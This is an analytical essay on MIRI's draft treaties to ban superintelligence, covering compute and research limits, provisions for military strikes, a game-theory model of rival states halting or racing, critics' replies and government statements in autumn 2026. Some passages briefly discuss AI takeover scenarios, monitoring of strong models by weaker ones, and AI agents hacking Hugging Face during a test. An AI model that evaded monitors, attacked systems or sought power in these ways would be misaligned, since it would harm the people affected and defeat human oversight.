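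By then, 16 chips could do in a week what takes them two years now, and nobody would have to report it. In December 2025 MIRI published an analysis suggesting that the true rate might be as high as 60-fold a year, which would shrink the 4.2 years to a little over one, so a cap on computation without limits on research might work for less than four years.

The book's treaty restricts any research that makes frontier models more capable or more efficient, and all research into AI other than machine learning. The US–China agreement restricts only work that would bring ASI materially closer or undermine inspections, and it expressly permits applied research such as medical diagnosis. It adds a whitelist of approved techniques for monitored training runs. Under both drafts, officials would decide which restricted research to ban and which only to supervise.

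Enforcement would involve interviews with researchers, checks on where they work and auditors inside some organisations. Scher and colleagues estimated that the leading companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. But a new method may need only a few people and ordinary computers, and Scher called this part of the plan one of its weak points. On LessWrong, a reader summed up the article as a committee that decides which research is forbidden. An author replied that the team did not yet have good answers on the details.

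### When members could use force

The TIME essay's idea of an airstrike reappears in Article XII, which is nearly the same in both drafts. The article authorises Protective Actions, the drafts' name for measures against suspected ASI projects.

A member first needs credible evidence that somebody is working towards ASI in breach of the limits, or is about to. The suspect may be another member, a country outside the agreement or a private group. Nobody has to prove that the suspect wants an ASI, because both drafts presume that anyone who breaks the training limits without permission wants one.

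The member should then try milder measures, such as imposing sanctions, freezing assets, refusing visas or appealing to the UN Security Council. It may skip them in an emergency or when time is short. Neither draft defines those conditions, and time would nearly always be short with a cluster that can reach the ceiling in three hours.

If the milder measures fail, a single member may act without waiting for a vote. It may sabotage the project by cyberattack, seize the chips or destroy them by military force, if the action is necessary and proportionate. It must limit harm to civilians "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements", which gives the attacker a lot of discretion. It may not annex territory or use the threat as a pretext to overthrow a government. It must publish a statement naming its targets and its conditions for stopping, and it must stop once the threat is gone.

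Other members promise not to retaliate against an action that meets these rules. Non-signatories make no such promise, so this does little to reduce the nuclear danger in Yudkowsky's example, in which Russia refuses to join.

The council reviews every action afterwards and can punish a member that misused the article. A majority of the book's 15-member council could rule against a great power. The two-member council decides by consensus, so the United States and China could apparently each block a finding against their own strikes.

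The drafters base all this on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter. Because that article refers to an armed attack, and a training run is not one, they have to interpret it broadly enough to cover pre-emption. Scher and colleagues list as precedents the cyberattack on Iran's uranium centrifuges, the Israeli and American airstrikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, and the 1998 bombing of Iraq. Those cases show that states take such action but don't establish that it is legal.

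Scher and colleagues wrote the threat into the text because they thought a clear warning deters better than a vague one, much as Yudkowsky had argued in 2023. Both drafts use softer language about nuclear war than he did. He had put preventing extinction above preventing a nuclear exchange, while their commentary calls an ASI built by a non-signatory "comparable in danger to a mass thermonuclear exchange".

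### A common danger between suspicious governments

The preamble is the same in substance in both drafts and is framed entirely around shared survival. The parties declare their alarm at "the deaths of all people and the end to all human endeavor", and they blame no country.

The rest of the US–China agreement deals with distrust, because Scher and colleagues expected each government to assume that the other was hiding chips. Each would therefore use its own spies to verify compliance, and the technical body would have to give both governments everything it learned. But the book's agency would normally keep what it learned about declared training runs to itself. Scher and colleagues also mention the option of switches that would let each country permanently disable the other's clusters.

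The agreement needs to guard against cheating even if a race to ASI kills the winner. Its commentary calls the incentives to cheat illusory, but a government that believes they are real will still cheat, and one that merely suspects its rival of believing this will want inspections.

Abecassis has described the agreement as a defensive military coalition, like those that former enemies have formed against an urgent common threat. The comparison fits Article XII well. But unlike in an ordinary alliance, any member with enough chips could create the threat, so members have to watch one another as closely as they watch outsiders.

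Scher and colleagues wrote that a deal must accommodate the strategic interests of both the United States and China. This is a retreat from Yudkowsky's advice not to frame anything as a conflict between national interests. It is probably sensible, because a treaty that works only between governments that already trust each other would be of little use to those two countries.

### Getting in and getting out

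Scher and colleagues sketched what they called a hypothetical scenario with six stages, since they did not expect governments to sign the whole agreement at once. The United States and China would begin with a joint declaration that included a promise not to strike first with AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Next they would set up secure channels between officials and warn each other of large training runs. They would then negotiate limits and test the inspections, and the agreement would take effect in the fourth stage. The last two stages would be solving the problems that make ASI dangerous and then building it safely.

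The book's draft treaty acknowledged that governments might prefer smaller steps, but advised against them on the grounds that the situation was already out of hand.

Leaving would be much harder than joining. A country would have to give 12 months' notice and, before leaving, hand over or disable its large clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment. It could still face Protective Actions afterwards. A LessWrong commenter asked what superpower would give away power it could never take back, and noted that the Soviet Union rejected international control of nuclear weapons after the Second World War. A co-author replied that the agreement presupposes leaders who already fear ASI, and that staying out would be unattractive because outsiders would lose access to AI chips. The co-author had little confidence in the exact withdrawal terms.

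The longest argument was about how the ban would end. Scher and colleagues suggested some conditions in their discussion, but not in the agreement's articles. These included a field of alignment research with years of successes behind it and a consensus that its methods work on ASI. Critics on LessWrong said the agreement had no exit plan. Some of them preferred Plan A, which Thomas Larsen and co-authors set out in *AI 2040: Plan A*. Under it, countries would also jointly control AI development, but they would let it continue slowly up to the strongest systems that people could still control, then use those systems for safety research.

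A defender of the agreement answered that its council could relax the limits once developers made a credible case for safety, and that specifying the conditions now would be false precision. A supporter of Plan A replied that once the council started approving new development, the world would be following Plan A anyway, but after the research ban had slowed alignment work for years. The supporter argued that researchers learn more from experiments on capable models, which can also help with the work.

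Another participant thought a government safety team could ask the international body for more computing power and have independent experts confirm the need. The agreement allows such exceptions, but either the United States or China could refuse one under the two-member council.

Scher and colleagues had a more basic objection to using AI for alignment research. They suspected that systems weak enough to be safe couldn't solve the problem quickly, and that any that could solve it might not be trustworthy. If they are right, an early exit is worth little. But if some systems are both safe and capable enough to help, the research ban could delay the work that would let governments lift it.

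## Whether rival states would act as if they shared one fate

Both draft treaties assume that leaders already fear ASI. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, Yudkowsky explained why even leaders who fear it would need a ban without gaps, and why he thinks enemies could abide by one.

Yudkowsky sorted dangerous products by whom they can kill. If a product endangers only customers who know the risk, he would usually leave the matter to them and the company. If it can harm bystanders, as cigarette smoke does, different cities and countries can try different laws. An ASI could kill people on the other side of the planet, so only an agreement between countries can deal with it. He made this point to some people proposing a national ban on new datacenters, and they later added to their proposal a rule against exporting GPUs to countries without similar regulations.

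Yudkowsky thought that closing 5 percent of AI research would save nobody. It would not even give people 5 percent more time, because research does not slow down in proportion to the number of researchers who stop. A ban that left out one capable country would have much the same weakness.

Yudkowsky cites nuclear nonproliferation as a precedent for cooperation. The United States and the Soviet Union hated each other, but they cooperated on much of the nonproliferation regime because the leaders of both expected to suffer in a nuclear war. Some people in the 1940s and 1950s had thought that only a world dictatorship could stop every country from getting the bomb. Without one, the bomb still spread more slowly than pessimists had forecast, for some decades at least.

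The two superpowers kept their own nuclear weapons, though, and cooperated to stop other countries from getting them. An ASI ban would require the leading countries to give up ASI themselves.

### A two-state game

A simple game with invented numbers illustrates when a shared fear is enough to make rival states halt. Two states each decide whether to halt or to build an ASI. Let *p* be the chance that ASI kills everyone, *W* the gain from winning the race, *L* the loss from losing it and *D* the loss from extinction.

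| What happens | Payoff to this state |
|---|---|
| Both halt | 0 |
| It builds alone | (1 − *p*)*W* − *pD* |
| Its rival builds alone | −(1 − *p*)*L* − *pD* |
| Both build | (1 − *p*)(*W* − *L*)/2 − *pD* |

The last row assumes that each state has an even chance of winning. The term *pD* is the same in every row except the first. This represents Yudkowsky's claim that states "live or die as one", since a state that halts while its rival builds is just as exposed to extinction as the builder.

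If the rival has halted, breaking the halt pays only when (1 − *p*)*W* − *pD* is above zero, which means

*p* < *W* ÷ (*W* + *D*).

With *W* = 1 and *D* = 9, the threshold is 10 percent. Above it, neither state gains by cheating, so a mutual halt is stable even without punishment.

A mutual race is also stable. Once its rival is building, a state faces the same risk of extinction whether it builds or halts, so the expected loss from extinction, *pD*, cancels out. Building then beats halting by (1 − *p*)(*W* + *L*)/2, which is positive unless extinction is certain. Each government could therefore keep racing because the other is, even if both are terrified of extinction.

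Governments also have to act on their own estimates of *p*, whatever the true figure is. Setting *L* = 1 as well gives these payoffs for a state that believes the risk is 5 percent and one that believes it is 30 percent:

| What happens | Believes 5% | Believes 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Both halt | 0 | 0 |
| It builds alone | +0.5 | −2.0 |
| Both build | −0.45 | −2.7 |
| Its rival builds alone | −1.4 | −3.4 |

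Suppose these two states face each other. The optimistic one breaks the halt because it expects to gain 0.5. The pessimistic one would not have broken the halt first, but once the other has, it prefers racing (−2.7) to watching (−3.4), so one optimistic state is enough to start a race.

The choice also depends on how much a state trusts its rival to halt. For the state that believes 30 percent, halting is better than building by 2.0 if the rival halts and worse by 0.7 if the rival builds. It should therefore halt if it thinks the rival is more than 26 percent likely to halt. For a state that believes 15 percent, that threshold is 63 percent. Inspections are therefore most useful to governments that are only moderately worried.

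Punishment can make up for a difference in beliefs. If other countries have an 80 percent chance of catching the optimist's project in time to stop it, the expected gain from cheating falls to 0.1, and a penalty of 0.125 for being caught, an eighth of the prize for winning, cancels it. Yudkowsky and Soares accept in *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, a page on their book's website, that some governments might not grasp the danger and that stopping a determined one might take military force. If that government has nuclear weapons, punishing it could harm the countries that do so by much more than 0.125.

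The threshold depends heavily on the invented values. A leader who cares about future generations might set *D* at 99, which would lower the threshold from 10 percent to 1 percent. A leader who expects ASI to bring enormous wealth might set *W* at 3, which would raise it from 10 percent to 25 percent. For roughly this second reason, one LessWrong commenter doubted that AI would ever get an equivalent of the Cold War arms treaties, since nuclear weapons cost money to maintain and advanced AI would make a lot of money, at least at first.

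The game also assumes that a second builder adds no danger, which is wrong if racing makes both sides careless. If the rival's project alone carries a 30 percent risk, a state does better to stay out when joining would push the total above about 38 percent. A government that thought the race itself was the main danger might therefore stop alone.

### How sure anyone can be of doom

Toby Ord's estimate of about 1 in 10 is at the illustrative threshold, and Yudkowsky's is far above it. Kraus (2025), reviewing Yudkowsky and Soares's book for the national security site Lawfare in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, argued that they had not established how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would defeat humanity, or what would happen before anyone built an ASI.

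The book's case on alignment relies heavily on an analogy with evolution, which favoured survival and reproduction but produced creatures that crave ice cream. Kraus replied that evolution had no engineer who could pause it, test the results and make changes. He also found it hard to rule out AI systems capable enough to help with alignment research and well-behaved enough not to murder anyone.

On whether AI could defeat humanity, he argued that intelligence is not the same as power. Cheap AI models could monitor stronger ones, and companies and biology labs could tighten their security. Billions of other AI agents might also obstruct a system trying to take over. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that nobody could keep those agents on humanity's side, but their answer depends on the first question, whether alignment is as hard as they think.

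Kraus's third doubt was about their story of an AI takeover, in which the company does no real safety testing and intelligence agencies blame human hackers for the AI's attacks. He thought people would notice sooner. Events in 2026 have so far supported him. AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an OpenAI test that summer, and by September heads of government were citing such incidents in public, though noticing the danger is easier than responding to it.

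Suppose, purely for illustration, that doom requires three independent things to go wrong, one for each question, and that each has even odds. The chance of extinction would be

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125,

or 12.5 percent, which is still above the threshold in the game. Kraus himself wrote that even a small chance of extinction is arguably too high. His objections do much more damage to Yudkowsky's certainty than to the case for a mutual halt. They do make a halt harder to negotiate, because well-informed governments could reasonably end up on either side of the threshold.

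### The dispute over whether a ban could hold

A LessWrong user who shared Yudkowsky's opposition to individual violence replied to his essay that international law could not prevent extinction either. The user mainly objected to the nuclear comparison. Each superpower knew that a first strike would not prevent retaliation, so both saw nuclear war as a loss for everyone. But the first country to build an ASI seems likely to win so completely that nobody can retaliate.

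The user thought this picture was probably wrong, and that a misaligned ASI would usually be a catastrophe whoever built it. But governments act on the payoffs they perceive. The user saw almost no chance of a consensus that would change those perceptions, and pointed out that most countries did little about climate change even after scientists agreed on it. Conclusive evidence about ASI would come too late to act on.

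One commenter on the post mostly agreed that perceptions would have to change before any treaty. This commenter thought most people in national security still see AI as a source of autonomous weapons and surveillance, and would behave very differently if they thought it could replace humanity. Another noted that climate scientists do not call warming an extinction risk, so warming is a poor guide to how governments would treat one. A third thought most people outside Silicon Valley already accept that machines vastly smarter than humans would be a threat but don't believe anyone will build them, though mass unemployment could quickly change that.

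**Broken promises.** North Korea signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons anyway. The commenter replied that North Korea badly wanted the bomb, yet its first test came 21 years after it signed. That is a long delay, but Yudkowsky suggested in 2023 that making ASI safe could take at least thirty years.

The Budapest Memorandum is a harder case. In 1994 Ukraine gave up the nuclear warheads on its territory in exchange for written guarantees of its sovereignty from Russia, the United States and Britain. Russia annexed part of Ukraine in 2014 and launched a full-scale invasion in 2022, and no foreign army intervened. The commenter answered that other countries held back because Russia had nuclear weapons, but still gave Ukraine a great deal of material support and would have done more if they had thought the war threatened all of humanity.

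The first part of this answer supports the critic, because several of the countries a ban most needs to restrain have nuclear weapons. A government deciding whether to close its own clusters may also conclude from Ukraine's experience that it is unwise to give up a powerful technology in return for a promise. In the game, this is the fear of ending up in the bottom row.

The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly ran Biopreparat, a bioweapons programme with tens of thousands of employees, from 1975 until the early 1990s. Western intelligence missed it for most of that time. The critic concluded that a flawed treaty would be worse than none, because it would stop the most cautious AI lab while authoritarian governments carried on. An ASI trained under such a government might also do worse things to people than kill them.

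The commenter thought that even a flawed treaty would gain at least a decade, because China would need that long to catch up if American labs stopped. That estimate wasn't based on a calculation, and it would be far too high if Chinese labs are already close behind. A stronger reply is that the Biological Weapons Convention has no inspection system, while MIRI's drafts consist largely of inspections. Biopreparat, though good evidence against a treaty that relies on trust, is therefore weaker evidence against one that puts monitors in datacenters.

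However, small groups of servers are harder for monitors to find than uranium enrichment plants, because they don't give off vibration, heat and traces of radiation as the plants do. The critic suggested that Russia could spread a training run across tens of thousands of ordinary servers. The commenter doubted it, because companies build datacenters to give chips fast connections, and thought that a project using anything near 1 percent of the world's ordinary processors would be easy to detect. Neither calculated how many processors such a run would need. They agreed that better algorithms were a serious problem, which is why the drafts restrict research as well as chips.

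One critic doubted that great powers would enforce a treaty, saying they tend to make the largest possible threat, retreat partway and declare success. A commenter cited decades of sanctions on Iran as a counterexample, but admitted that enforcing a treaty is hard when the parties are nuclear powers with a motive to cheat. Someone else replied that countries often fail to enforce their domestic laws too, and nobody concludes from this that a legal system isn't real.

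Another participant thought the real obstacle was domestic. In this participant's view, the American government and the leading AI companies had already decided to race together, and a handful of people far ahead of the rest of the world wanted to get further ahead. The two-state game leaves out this possibility because each country is a single player. If a few people expect to collect most of *W* while everyone bears *D*, a country can race against the interests of most of its own citizens, and persuading Beijing would not fix that.

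Another commenter argued that countries will accept a universal mechanism only if the agency running it has an extremely narrow mandate. Counting chips is a fairly narrow task, but restricting research, as MIRI's drafts do, gives officials a power over ideas that a suspicious government could expect its rivals to abuse.

### What governments said in autumn 2026

The UN General Assembly opened in late September 2026, the same week Chinese President Xi Jinping visited Washington. Several governments had to say publicly what kind of problem they thought AI was.

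On 21 September, leaders and ministers from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission issued *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which the President of Finland published. They wrote that AI must remain under human control, without blaming any country or mentioning an AI race. They asked UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI systems cross certain capability thresholds. The call is close in tone to Yudkowsky's framing, but the signatories did not mention extinction or ask for a ban.

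Neither the United States nor China signed, and no signatory has nuclear weapons of its own. The countries most willing to speak of a common danger were mostly those least able to build an ASI or to stop others by force. The Netherlands is a partial exception because the chip industry depends on ASML's machines.

*Statement* (Aguirre, 2026), a response from the Future of Life Institute, recounts the rest of the week at the UN. The secretary-general, António Guterres, called for "responsible pacing" of AI. Sam Altman, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and Hugging Face's Clément Delangue asked the Security Council for international cooperation, common standards for testing models and better disclosure of incidents. Amodei said that AI, if managed poorly, could be "a risk to humanity as a whole", according to AsiaOne's *Tech leaders to UN* (2026), but these requests are much smaller than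 Yudkowsky's.

President Trump took the opposite view. He told the General Assembly that "whoever wins superintelligence wins" and that the United States was leading China by a lot, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). He also repeated his opposition to what he called a "globalist scheme to control" AI. ABC7 San Francisco's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026) reports that nine days earlier he had said winning would help deal with the risks. Winning would help only if the winner could control the superintelligence it built.

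Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar presented a bill the next day that would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reports that the bill's definition of superintelligence covers any system that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity, and that some violations could bring up to 20 years in prison. The article also reports that the bill was unlikely to pass the Republican Congress.

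That department would have to work with the State Department towards international agreements to ban superintelligence. But the United States would pause without waiting for those agreements, and Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the technology industry, objected to stopping at home first. They worry about the bottom row of the game. Sanders urged Trump to work with Xi on limits, and Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, asked for an agreement with China on basic inspections and safety standards.

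TIME published another article on the subject the same day, by Andrea Miotti, head of ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns for a ban. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026), Miotti urged governments to act without waiting for another warning shot. He had argued in an earlier essay, *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (2026), that no country has an interest in anyone, "including itself", building superintelligence. A guest commentary for RUSI, a British defence think tank, made the same argument and proposed that Britain ban superintelligence at home, then assemble a coalition.

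Both texts openly appeal to national interest. In the earlier essay, Miotti lists export controls, sanctions and intelligence cooperation as ways to deter outsiders, but not the airstrikes Yudkowsky would allow. He also counts it as an advantage that Western countries and like-minded democracies control the chip supply chain. That control would help with enforcement, but a Chinese official could read his point as a description of American leverage.

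Trump and Xi agreed that week to set up a channel between their governments for AI incidents, according to the White House account in Yonhap's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reports that they also planned a dialogue on superintelligence, to meet by November. Secure channels are the second stage of the path Scher and colleagues sketched towards their agreement, so this was a real step, though far from limits on training. Analysts in ABC News's *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) saw a risk shared by both countries but still overshadowed by competition.

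In November, CBS asked Trump whether the United States should accept AI's risks to stay ahead of China. According to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026), he answered that the risks were manageable and that he didn't mind guardrails, but that he did not want regulations to leave the country in "a deep second position" behind China, which he said had no such restrictions. In the terms of the game, he believed *p* was low and feared a large *L*. Taken literally, his condition rules out stopping alone but allows a limit that binds both countries equally. Given his speech at the UN, he is unlikely to accept such a limit from a global body, so the remaining option is a direct deal with Xi.

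Later that month, Trump warned against robust regulation that would "stifle" the industry, days after the United States moved to limit several countries from giving Chinese companies remote access to advanced AI chips, according to Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026). MIRI's drafts would also keep AI chips from countries outside the agreement, but the countries imposing those controls would have stopped their own largest training runs. The United States was restricting China's computing power while American companies kept building AI, which gives China's government little reason to think that the Americans fear ASI more than they fear losing the race to build it.
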